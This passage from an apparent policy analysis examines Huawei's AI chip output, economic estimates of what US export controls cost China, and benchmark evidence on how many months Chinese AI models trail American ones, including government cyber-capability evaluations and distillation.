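The 1% figure is closer to a lower bound than a forecast because it leaves out chips that use slower memory. One of these, the 950PR, adds about 380,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, three times as much as the chips with Chinese HBM. Huawei has announced a 960PR for the third quarter of 2027, and if it also uses slower memory, output in 2028 could be well above a million H100-equivalents. On the other hand, Epoch AI assumes that neither the supply of logic dies nor packaging, the assembly of dies and memory into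 a chip, will limit production.

Huawei's share of world output can also be a misleading measure of the economic loss. Twelve million H100-equivalents in one year would be more than four times all the compute that Chinese companies could use in early 2026. Chinese businesses might then have enough for most of their work, even though the country remained far behind the United States strategically.

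### Clusters, electricity, subsidies and better-adapted models

Huawei answers these comparisons by arguing that customers buy systems rather than single chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs, while Nvidia's rack links 72 chips. According to Blablová and Rahman's specifications, the 384 Ascends have 1.6 times the 16-bit speed of 72 B300s and twice the total memory speed, but draw three times as much power. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) reports Huawei's claim that customers have installed more than 1,000 systems built from 910Cs. Huawei's next system links 8,192 chips, and the company says clusters of 100,000 will follow.

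Large clusters particularly suit models that have many sections, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Many recent models are built this way. Spreading the experts over more chips gives the model more memory and reduces the work each weak chip has to do. But Huawei can't make 8,192 chips all communicate with each other at full speed, as the chips in Nvidia's rack can. Messages between distant chips pass through shared links that may be congested. Epoch AI notes that Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how serious this is.

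Clustering also doesn't increase the number of chips, so giving one developer a powerful machine leaves fewer chips for others. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, half of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. That would suit a government that wants one leading developer, but not the many businesses that would also have used the chips.

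McGuire notes that China generates at least as much electricity as the United States, so it can power inefficient clusters. Cheap power saves little money, however, because electricity is a small part of the cost of computing. The main benefit of ample power is that shortages are less likely to delay new data centres.

SMIC's low yields make its AI chips expensive, and Blablová and Rahman report that it needs state support to bear the cost. A state fund also invested $2 billion in CXMT. Such support can pay for new factories years before they would be profitable, but it doesn't eliminate the cost of wasted wafers. Taxpayers bear that cost instead of the companies that buy the chips, so an estimate of the cost of exclusion should include it.

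Developers can also adapt their models to Huawei's hardware. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model, released in April 2026, for Ascend chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026), DeepSeek gave early access to Huawei but not to Nvidia or AMD. V4 has up to a trillion parameters but uses only about 37 billion per token, so it needs relatively little arithmetic for its size. Epoch AI thinks such cooperation could start a cycle in which demanding customers expose faults, Huawei improves its software and chips, and more developers switch to them. So far the evidence concerns inference, where Huawei's disadvantage was already smaller.

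### Whether denial speeds up substitution

Orders that would otherwise have gone to Nvidia give Huawei money for research and a reason to improve its software, so the harm to China from exclusion could shrink over time. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite the precedent of Britain, which restricted exports of textile machinery during the industrial revolution but did not stop rival industries in the United States and continental Europe from acquiring the technology. They see little evidence that a performance gap created by export controls will last long.

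Market shares fit this argument. Nvidia claims it had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls. According to IDC, Nvidia had 55% in 2025 and Chinese suppliers had 41%. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia's share fell to 34%, while Huawei had 28% and four other Chinese companies together had 19%. Huawei expects its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026.

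The shares overstate what Chinese suppliers have achieved, because they count chips regardless of computing power and rise automatically when Nvidia sells less. Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer chips in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, while Huawei's shipments rose by at most 270,000. It is also unclear what the remaining 678,000 Nvidia chips were. Hardly any can have been H200s, and IDC did not specify whether it included smuggled chips. China's own import restrictions also hold down Nvidia's share.

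A stronger objection is that China wanted its own chips anyway. Its 2017 AI plan already listed hardware as a weakness, and Patel and colleagues argue that the drive for self-sufficiency would continue even if Nvidia could sell freely. But Nvidia still dominated the market five years after that plan, so the government evidently had not persuaded companies to give up better chips. The controls left those companies less choice.

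Barring Nvidia's chips increases demand for Huawei's Ascends, but the controls also cover lithography machines and HBM, which limits how many Ascends Huawei can make. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could have made over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had had enough HBM. The rising price of Huawei's chips suggests that supply, not demand, now limits substitution. Controls on finished chips alone might well have undermined themselves quickly, but the combination has probably delayed China's recovery.

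In response to the ban on lithography machines, Huawei plans to stack two or more layers of transistors, a method it calls LogicFolding, and to match the density of a far more advanced process by 2031. Export controls don't cover many of the key tools for this. Huawei says a phone chip made this way in 2026 has 54% more transistors per square millimetre. AI chips are much harder to stack because they are larger and hotter. If only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies work, both dies will work in little more than 1% of random pairs, so Huawei would have to test the dies before joining them. Huawei doesn't plan to use the method in an Ascend AI chip until 2030, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia to stack denser dies from 2028.

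The textile example does not show how long China would take to catch up. Britain's restrictions lasted until the middle of the nineteenth century, so they could have done real harm for decades even though they eventually failed. Whether a ten-year bargain is worthwhile could depend on whether China catches up in 2030 or 2040, but the engineering evidence does not extend far beyond 2030.

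## Economic models: the loss in output

A Chinese company that can't get good AI chips produces less than it otherwise would, and economists express the total effect as a share of GDP. Their estimates for China range from 0.05% to more than 10%, mainly because some economists studied the controls of October 2022 and others studied an almost complete break in trade between China and the West. Few of the estimates include the growth that AI itself may bring.

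### Forecasts made after October 2022

Two banks and a consultancy forecast the loss to China's economy within months of the October 2022 controls. Pan, in *US chip restrictions could cost 0.6 per cent of China's GDP*, reported that economists at the British bank Barclays expected a loss of up to 0.6% of GDP. They called this manageable, but thought the loss could grow if the United States extended the controls to simpler chips or to supplies from other countries. In their worst case, China would lose 3% of GDP. Pan gives no period for either figure and doesn't name the sectors that would account for the losses.

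Goldman Sachs expected the controls to take 0.26 percentage points off China's growth in 2023, according to the South China Morning Post's *Starved of chips, China's bid to topple US as No 1 economy*. It expected them to lower GDP by 1.7 points in the medium term, or about 0.4 points a year for four years, an estimate that circulated in early 2023. The bank assumed that the first losses would fall mainly on makers of chips and computers, with a small effect on specialised equipment. Its China economists, Shan, Wei and colleagues, wrote in their November 2022 outlook that industries using advanced chips would also lose output in the medium term.

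Oxford Economics' *Implications of US semiconductor export controls for China* (2023) has the lowest figures. The consultancy expected a loss of about 0.05% of GDP in 2023, rising to a cumulative 0.8% at most between 2024 and 2026.

The two newspaper articles and Oxford Economics' public summary don't give a separate figure for AI. The forecasts covered restrictions that went well beyond AI chips. *Freeze in Place*, an analysis of the October 2022 rules by the American research firm Rhodium Group, explains that the rules also covered anything Chinese factories could use to make advanced chips, including memory chips. Much of the forecast damage was therefore to China's chip industry. Goldman published its outlook 13 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its figures are very unlikely to include the AI boom that followed.

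China's growth since then can't confirm or refute these forecasts, because nobody can observe how fast the economy would have grown without the controls. The expected effects were also small compared with other influences on growth. Shan and colleagues estimated that the property slump took 2.2 points off growth in 2022 and would take off another 1.5 in 2023, about six times their bank's figure for chips. They also assumed China would start to lift its Covid restrictions in April 2023, but the government abandoned most of them in December 2022.

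Oxford Economics expected most of the damage to come late, partly because Chinese companies had stockpiles and partly because restricted chips would make up a growing share of what industry buys. Both assumptions look right so far. Huawei was still using stockpiled foreign memory in 2026, and demand for AI chips has grown greatly. But the United States has changed its controls several times since 2023, so forecasts made that year for 2026 are based on a policy that no longer exists.

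### Models of a wider break in trade

Economists have also estimated the cost of much larger breaks in trade. In 2016, Rhodium Group's *The Price of Digital Divorce* used a standard trade model to estimate what China would lose by shutting out all foreign information and communications technology. The loss was 1.77% of GDP if Chinese companies could easily replace foreign products and their productivity didn't suffer, and more than 12% if replacement was hard and productivity fell sharply. Rhodium assumed the fall in productivity because the model could not calculate it.

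Rhodium also claimed that even the smallest loss would cost China $14 trillion over ten years, a figure it reached by taking a further 1.77% off GDP every year. But the model gives only a single reduction in the level of output, and a constant loss of 1.77% would total about $2.5 trillion over the same period. The cost of losing foreign technology therefore depends heavily on whether the loss lowers output once or slows growth every year.

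Cerdeiro, Eugster and colleagues (2021), in *Sizing Up the Effects of Technological Decoupling*, tried to calculate the effect on growth instead of assuming it. Their study for the International Monetary Fund (IMF) simulates countries that stop trading high-tech goods with each other. It combines three kinds of loss:

- Companies lose export customers and pay more for imports, so they invest and hire less.
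- Workers and capital move into industries where the country is less productive, which economists call misallocation.
- Fewer ideas arrive from abroad, so productivity grows more slowly.

For the third loss, Cerdeiro and colleagues used data on patents and research spending to estimate how much each leading country had gained from research done in the others. Foreign research added 0.4 to 0.5% a year to labour productivity between 2000 and 2013. In the simulation, countries that stop trading high-tech goods with each other also stop learning from each other for eight years. Productivity growth then returns to normal over three years, but the level of productivity stays permanently lower than it would have been. A country that had been gaining 0.2 percentage points a year from a former partner would be about 1.6% less productive after the eight years.

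The study gives exact figures for China's loss from misallocation, which depends on who takes part in the break.

| China stops high-tech trade with | Loss if other countries trade with everyone | Loss if other countries must choose a side |
|---|---|---|
| The United States | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| The United States and Germany, which also stop trading with each other | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| All members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries | 2.8% | 3.9% |

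When Cerdeiro and colleagues add the other two losses, many economies lose around 5% of GDP, and China usually loses the most. China's loss from misallocation is three to five times as large in a break with the whole OECD as in a break with the United States alone.

*The Impact of Geopolitical Conflicts on Trade, Growth, and Innovation* (Góes and Bekkers, 2022) assumes that companies get new ideas from the inputs they buy, so productivity in each industry depends on how productive its suppliers are and how much it buys from each. If a Chinese factory replaces a German machine with a less advanced domestic one, its costs rise at once, and from then on it also learns less from its supplier.

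A parameter called β sets how quickly ideas spread. Góes and Bekkers simulated the years 2004 to 2019 with many values of β and chose 0.44 because it came closest to countries' actual growth. This grounds the model in real data, but poor countries may have caught up for reasons unrelated to imports, such as better schools, and the model would then overstate how much trade contributed to their growth.

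Góes and Bekkers modelled a world split into a Western and an Eastern bloc, with trade costs high enough to cut trade between the two by 98%. Over the years to 2040, real income is 8 to 12% lower in the Eastern bloc, which includes China, India and Russia, and 1 to 8% lower in the Western bloc. Slower learning accounts for most of the damage in poorer countries. In India, the immediate effects of lost trade reduce real income by only 1 to 2%, while slower learning reduces it by 7 to 10%. China's loss is probably between 8 and 10%, because Góes and Bekkers report that moving Latin America into the Eastern bloc would reduce that loss by about one percentage point, or 15% of the loss.

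These figures cover far more than AI chips. Góes and Bekkers model the loss of almost all trade between the blocs, and the IMF study models the loss of trade in electronics, machinery and transport equipment, which includes cars. In both, China also loses its exports to the other side, which would continue under a ban on selling it chips. When Góes and Bekkers limited the break to electronic equipment, which still includes phones, computers and every other kind of chip, losses fell to between 0.4 and 1.9%. In an economy of $20 trillion, that would be $80 billion to $380 billion a year.

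The electronics simulation could understate the cost of losing AI chips. It calculates other industries' losses from how much they spend on electronics, so it shows hardly any loss in the rest of the Chinese economy. A bank or drug company spends little on chips, but AI could still greatly change its productivity.

It is also doubtful how far ideas about AI travel with imported goods, since developers learn from published papers and from models that anyone can download. Companies that lose a foreign supplier may also do more research of their own. Ma, Wang and Zhu (2026), in *Trade War and Technology Rivalry*, allow for this by modelling companies' own research as well as imported ideas. They estimated the link between trade and ideas from sudden shifts in trade and the patent citations that followed, as an earlier version of the paper explains (Ma, Wang and Zhu, 2025).

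They tested the model against the American export controls on China, which makes their work more relevant to chips than the older studies. In their simulations, the controls slow technological progress in both countries. China receives far fewer ideas from abroad, and American companies do less research because their market is smaller.

Another IMF study, *The Price of De-Risking* (Cerdeiro, Kamali and colleagues, 2024), considers a different kind of harm, in which companies keep producing but with worse inputs, much like a Chinese developer that switches from Nvidia to Huawei. It finds that losses in semiconductors fall more heavily on China than on other countries.

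In at least one model, the United States loses more than China. *Impact of Technological Decoupling between the United States and China on Trade* (Jinji and Ozawa, 2024) includes the technology that multinational companies transfer to their foreign factories. According to a summary by ITIF, a Washington think tank, technology restrictions reduce welfare by 0.33% in the United States and 0.13% in China (*US Export Controls Reduce Foreign Direct Investment by 13 Percent*, 2024). This is probably because American companies lose the income from technology they use in China when they can no longer transfer it.

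### Evidence from companies

Studies of individual companies could test these models. The US Entity List names companies that American firms may not supply without a licence, so researchers can compare the patents, sales or investment of companies on the list with those of similar companies that are not. *Technological Decoupling* (Cao, De Nicola and colleagues, 2024) examines how American restrictions have affected innovation by Chinese firms.

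Comparisons between listed and unlisted companies are hard to convert into an estimate of national loss. The US government tends to list companies that are already advanced, and these might have developed differently from others even without the listing. Unlisted Chinese competitors may also gain the customers that a listed company loses, which makes the difference between the two groups larger than the loss to China. The controls on AI chips apply to the whole country, so there are no unaffected Chinese companies for comparison. Patents are also a poor guide to output, since a company may file more of them because it has to replace foreign parts.

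Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, cites Federal Reserve researchers who found that Chinese companies under export controls turn to suppliers outside the United States, including Chinese ones. This matters for the models because switching suppliers reduces the loss, though with AI chips the new supplier's product is usually worse.

Withholding chips also costs the side that does it, which affects whether others believe its threat. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) estimates that American chip companies would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year, nearly a quarter of their worldwide revenue, and cut research spending by $14 billion. These figures assume complete decoupling, in which the companies lose all their Chinese sales of every type of chip. If they lost a quarter of those sales, revenue would fall by $19 billion and research spending by about $3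 billion. ITIF also assumes that the companies couldn't sell the chips elsewhere. Rhodium's estimate for the October 2022 controls was much lower, with an immediate cost to American makers of chipmaking equipment starting at $1.4 billion, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Costs of New China-Related Export Controls Could 'Rise Quickly,' Firm Says* (2022). Investors seem to have expected worse, since the Federal Reserve researchers found that controls on chips reduced the market value of American companies by more than $150 billion, though that sum reflects many years of expected profits and isn't comparable with a year's lost sales. A threat to withhold only AI chips would be cheaper to carry out, and therefore easier to believe, than ITIF's main figure suggests.

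### The growth that AI may bring

Most of these models treat chips as an ordinary input whose importance depends only on how much companies spend on it. They leave out the possibility that AI will make the whole economy grow faster. If it does, a country with too few chips will get the extra growth later than it could have.

A simple approximation gives the size of this loss. Let g be the growth that AI adds each year, in percentage points, and let L be the number of years by which the lack of chips delays it. In any given year, the excluded country has only the gains that it would have had L years earlier with full access. Its yearly output is therefore lower by about

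loss (in per cent) = g × L

| Growth added by AI each year (g) | Delay (L) | Loss of yearly output | In a $20 trillion economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 6 months | 0.05% | $10 billion |
| 1.5 points | 1 year | 1.5% | $300 billion |
| 10 points | 1 year | 10% | $2 trillion |

The approximation is slightly too high when g is large. If AI alone made output grow by 10% a year, a one-year delay would leave output 9.1% lower.

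Economists disagree widely about g. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu of MIT estimated that AI would raise American productivity by at most about 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 points a year. He reasoned that companies would find it profitable to use AI for only about 5% of the work in the economy in that time, and that it would cut the cost of that work by about 14%. Multiplying the two gives 0.7%. In 2023, economists at Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could take over up to a quarter of current work and, once companies had widely adopted it, add about 1.5 points a year to American productivity growth for a decade.

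The two estimates differ mainly in their assumptions about how much work AI will do. Acemoglu relied on studies of systems from 2023 or earlier, so his figure is probably too low if later systems can do much more. Goldman's figure depends on companies reorganising their work around AI, but similar changes took decades with earlier technologies such as electricity. Neither estimate covers the case in which AI does most of the work of researchers and engineers. Erdil and Besiroglu, in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), considered that case and judged growth about ten times as fast as today's to be plausible but far from certain. A g of 10 would be modest compared with the effect of such growth.

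If the controls delay Chinese AI by one year, Acemoglu's figure implies that China loses 0.07% of GDP, or $14 billion a year, and Goldman's implies a loss of $300 billion a year, more than twenty times as much. Disagreement about the length of the delay matters much less, because a two-year delay implies a loss only four times as large as a six-month delay. Better chip counts would therefore do little to settle how much output China loses.

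The calculation based on black-market prices gave a loss of about 0.25% of GDP. The formula gives the same result if AI adds half a percentage point to annual growth and the delay is six months. The companies that buy smuggled chips may well expect more growth than that, but they have no reason to pay for benefits that go to their customers or competitors.

L in the formula should count only the delay that the controls cause, as with the compute gap. L also differs from the lag between the best Chinese and American systems. A country may have excellent models but too few chips to run them for everyone who would benefit, and L then depends on how late AI reaches ordinary businesses. Huawei's chips are about four years behind Nvidia's, but Chinese businesses may get the benefits of AI with a shorter delay, because they can use more chips or smaller models.

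The loss also ends once the country catches up, whereas the damage in the IMF study is permanent. If AI adds 1.5 percentage points to annual growth for ten years and then stops adding growth, a country with a one-year delay loses about 1.5% of output in each of ten years and catches up in the eleventh. Its total loss is about 15% of one year's GDP. The outcome would be much worse if AI helped developers build better AI, because the leading country might then pull further ahead and L would grow.

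A high g can give a government a reason to join a coalition or a reason to stay out. If the coalition's rules slow down a member's own AI by M years, for instance by limiting the training of new models, the member loses about g × M, which is part of K, the cost of the obligations. Suppose exclusion would delay AI by one year and membership by six months. Goldman's value of g then makes membership worth 0.75% of GDP, or $150 billion a year, before subtracting other costs such as inspections. With Acemoglu's value, membership is worth only $7 billion a year, and the other costs could easily exceed that. But if membership would delay AI more than exclusion would, a higher g strengthens the case for staying out.

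## Observed AI systems: how far behind excluded developers are

The performance of Chinese models is evidence of how long a lack of chips delays a country's AI and how far behind a rival it leaves that country. By most measures in 2026, the best Chinese models were four to eight months behind the best American ones, a surprisingly small gap for developers with so much less compute.

### How analysts measure a lag

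Analysts measure a lag by finding when a leading model first reached the score of the follower's best model. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into one number. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 on the index. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 on 18 November. K2.6 therefore roughly matched the best American model available until mid-November, so it was five months behind when it was released.

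Epoch AI made such a comparison for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using the best open-weight model available that day. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and most of the strongest ones are Chinese. The average lag was four months when an open model counted as having caught up unless the earlier model was better by a statistically significant margin. It would have been six months if the open model had needed a higher score than the earlier one. A separate Epoch AI comparison of all Chinese models since 2023, open or not, finds an average lag of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14.

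These figures are backward-looking. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 distinguishes them from the forward-looking gap, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. The two are equal only if the follower keeps up its pace. A government deciding whether to join a coalition needs the forward-looking gap, but nobody can observe it until the follower has reached the leader's present level.

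### Tests by the American and British governments

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that newer Chinese model, from the company formerly called Zhipu, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 of April 2026 for comparison.

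| Benchmark and task | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive: break into deliberately vulnerable software | 32 | 39.3 | 70.5 |
| PortBench: rewrite a program in another language | 43.8 | 41.7 | 78.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fix reported faults in real software | 73.6 | 75.3 | 81.0 |
| FrontierScience: answer olympiad questions in science | 73.5 | 74.5 | 79.0 |
| GPQA Diamond: answer graduate-level science questions | 90.4 | 91.4 | 95.5 |
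| OTIS-AIME: solve school competition mathematics | 97.1 | 98.6 | 100 |

The Chinese models come close in science and mathematics, where all three score highly, but fall far behind on CTF-Archive and PortBench. PortBench is also not public, so developers can't prepare for it.

To combine such results, CAISI uses a method from educational testing. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The chance that a model solves a task is

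p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving. A lag of eight months can therefore mean a large difference in ability.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, compares the cyberattack skills of GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro with those of earlier American models. It uses 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. With five attempts at each task, GLM-5.2 did as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and V4 Pro did as well as Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

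AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers. It estimates that the 32-step attack would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5 had, which put it almost seven months behind. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks, and a model may stall because it can't keep to a long plan rather than because it lacks hacking skill. Overall, AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for the open models of January to September 2025.

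Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, shows how much the lag varies with the task. It beat the leading American models on the evaluation site Arena's test of web page programming, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found that K3 reached step 17 of the network attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The institutes also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best American models were able to run arbitrary code in about 20 cases on average, while K3 could not do so in any.

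### Results since October 2026

Later results conflict. On 5 October, Bloomberg Intelligence announced that the American lead had shrunk to a record low of 3%, from 15% early in the year. According to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, the figure compares scores on one benchmark, LiveBench, where DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had 81.1 and the best Anthropic model 83.4. A gap in scores doesn't show how far behind a developer is in time. If the leader needed six months to gain its last two points, a model two points behind is six months behind.

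Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* lists an October finding that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in cyber tasks. In a September test that required reasoning about photographs of half-assembled furniture, open models were about seven months behind. *China's AI runs on American chips*, published in December by the non-profit 80,000 Hours, gives an average lag of six and a half months across dozens of tests.

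At the end of November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the lag could grow to nine months. This forecast rests on the loss of rented chips and on American companies' efforts to stop others from copying their models. The article also reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points on an index by the firm Artificial Analysis, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests in a way that slightly lowered Chinese models' standing, so part of the gap comes from the new tests rather than from a change in the models.

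### Why the lag is shorter than the compute gap suggests

80,000 Hours says that the United States has about 16 times as much AI compute as China, and that researchers estimate this difference alone would put China about 13 months behind. The observed lag is half that. The 16-fold difference and the 13-month estimate would fit a rough rule that each fourfold difference in compute adds six and a half months of lag, which is useful for comparing the explanations.

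Part of the answer is that Chinese developers have more compute than a count of Chinese-made and legally imported chips would indicate. ChinaTalk's inventory, which includes smuggled and rented chips, implies that American companies have at most about six times as much. By the rule, a sixfold gap would mean a lag of about eight months, only two months longer than the observed lag. Rented chips have helped with training. 80,000 Hours recounts that in 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data, because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the finished model.

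National totals aren't enough to judge this, however, because some of the best Chinese models come from small companies. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu together, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Under the rule, a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute would be nearly 11 months behind.

#### Training on the outputs of leading models

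Such a developer can catch up through distillation, which means sending a stronger model many questions, recording the answers, and training its own model to reproduce them. This takes little data. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distillation, and says Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. Several leading Chinese developers deny that their progress comes from distillation.

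Distillation has limits. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a mathematics benchmark, close to R1's 79.8%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. A distilled model may also do well on the kinds of question its developer collected and poorly on others. Developers still have to train it by trial and error on long tasks, which takes compute. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weak results in developing exploits, although there could be other reasons, such as a lack of suitable training tasks.

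Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts a tenfold disadvantage in compute severalfold but doesn't eliminate it. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates that distillation closes about half the gap between American and Chinese models, an effect 80,000 Hours compares to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. IFP favours tight export controls, and its estimate supports that position by implying that the short lag doesn't prove chips matter little. But Epoch AI, which argues for no particular policy here, reaches a similar view from evidence it calls limited.

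If this is right, China's position depends on access to American models as well as chips, and American companies can restrict the models separately. Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October. A coalition that offered chips but blocked distillation of its members' models might give a new member less than it expected.

#### Published research and imitation

Developers also learn from each other's papers and products, and from staff who change employers. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other developers released similar models within months, some using several times less training compute. Outside language models, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

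Imitation can explain why followers stay months behind rather than years, but it can't easily explain why a lack of compute sets them back so little, because American developers read Chinese papers too. A developer that knew every detail of a new method on the day it was released would still need perhaps three months for a training run, and in practice it knows much less. MiniMax and Zhipu use far more compute on experiments than on the final training of their models, which they would be unlikely to do if they could copy what works.

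#### Benchmark scores and unreleased models

The true lag may also be longer than the measured one. Developers choose which results to publish and can tune a model to well-known tests. V4 Pro was about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek selected for its own report, but eight months behind on CAISI's. *Keeping up with the GPTs* warns that distillation makes tuning to tests more likely. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

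Private tests can instead understate Chinese models' abilities, because many evaluators run the models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured service lowers the score. CAISI avoided this by running V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 itself and checking that it could reproduce some of the developers' own results. Its finding of a six-to-eight-month lag is therefore among the more reliable, and it suggests that tuning accounts for a few months at most. Chinese models are also useful outside tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast, whereas hardly anyone used R1 for paid work.

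The measured lag also leaves out the time before a model's release. American companies sometimes keep their most capable models to themselves for safety or competitive reasons, and Epoch AI's index excludes models without enough public results. If a company had used a model internally for two months before releasing it, a measured lag of six months would really be eight. Chinese companies may also hold models back, but those that give their models away to win users have less reason to wait.

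#### The loose link between training compute and scores

Developers with similar compute get very different results. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, and that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. K2.5 scored slightly higher, 148.2 to 147.4, with about a ninetieth of the compute. Methods had improved in the meantime, and Epoch AI calls its Grok 4 estimate speculative and says the model was probably inefficient for its size. GPT-5 is a fairer comparison for the American developers. It scored 150.0, and OpenAI used about 11 times as much compute to train it as Moonshot used for K2.5.

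Training a model takes a small part of a leading developer's compute. Most goes to experiments, which determine how good the next model will be. A company may match last year's best model with little compute because others have already run the experiments that showed how to build it.

### How much of the lag the controls cause

Chinese companies would probably have less compute than American ones even with free access to chips, so the controls cause only part of the lag. Free access would multiply China's yearly chip supply by 1.7 to 2.9. If the companies' total compute eventually grew in the same proportion, the lag would shrink by roughly two and a half to five months under the fourfold rule. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI could add 1.5 percentage points to yearly growth. At that rate, a delay of that length would cost 0.3 to 0.6% of GDP, or about $60 billion to $125 billion a year.

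The same rule can be used to guess the effect of the November 2026 restrictions. Rented chips make up 36% of ChinaTalk's total, and losing them all would add about two months to the lag. These results are all weak evidence, since the rule rests on a single pair of estimates and does not account for distillation. If Chinese developers can copy most of what they need from released American models, more chips would improve their models by less than the rule predicts.

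### What the scores leave out

Benchmark scores measure the quality of a model's work but not how much of that work a country can run. CAISI tested V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on Nvidia H200s and newer chips, so the results would have been the same even if no company in China could have run the models for its customers. Serving millions of users takes many chips every day, and so does running agents, which are models that work through long tasks on their own.

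K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, and the best American model completed it in seven of ten. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. If these rates held and the attempts were independent, the American model would have a 91% chance of at least one success in two attempts. K3 would need 22 attempts, and up to 2.2 billion tokens, for a 90% chance. An excluded state can make up for a weaker model by running it more often, but the extra runs require compute, which it lacks.

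Running many agents also speeds up AI research. Epoch AI considers the gains modest so far but expects them to grow within a few years, and developers with more chips would benefit most.

The popularity of Chinese models is poor evidence that China has enough computing capacity. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in July, models from five Chinese companies held the top five places on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which programmers use many models. Because the weights are public, customers and foreign hosting companies can run these models on chips outside China. This spreads Chinese technology without using Chinese compute, but the hosting companies collect much of the revenue. 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

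### What Chinese developers say about shortages

In February 2025, soon after R1 made DeepSeek famous, the company stopped accepting new payments from business users and blamed a lack of server capacity. Zhipu limited new subscriptions to its programming service in early 2026 and then raised the price. Its founder, Tang Jie, has said that the gap between Chinese and American AI may be widening. Turning away paying customers is better evidence of a shortage than such statements, because it costs the company money, while the people making the statements would like more chips and more state support.

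Zhipu has also postponed new models since the November rule because it lost access to advanced chips, according to a Reuters report summarised by Tom's Hardware. If the report is right, this is the most direct evidence yet that exclusion delays Chinese AI. However, one company's schedule can slip for many reasons, and a company has an incentive to blame American policy rather than admit to a failed training run.

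AISI calculated in July that a full attempt at its network attack test cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, compared with $46 and $1.19 with the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised rates. A shortage of chips would normally raise prices, but the low Chinese prices may reflect efficient models and investors' willingness to accept losses as much as spare capacity. V4 Pro needs little arithmetic per token, and Chinese developers are in a price war that Bloomberg Intelligence thinks could keep the industry unprofitable until 2030.

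### Cyber and military uses

Some attacks need very little compute. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks on the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by studying security fixes that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Export controls won't prevent a state that can afford a few thousand chips from doing this on a large scale.

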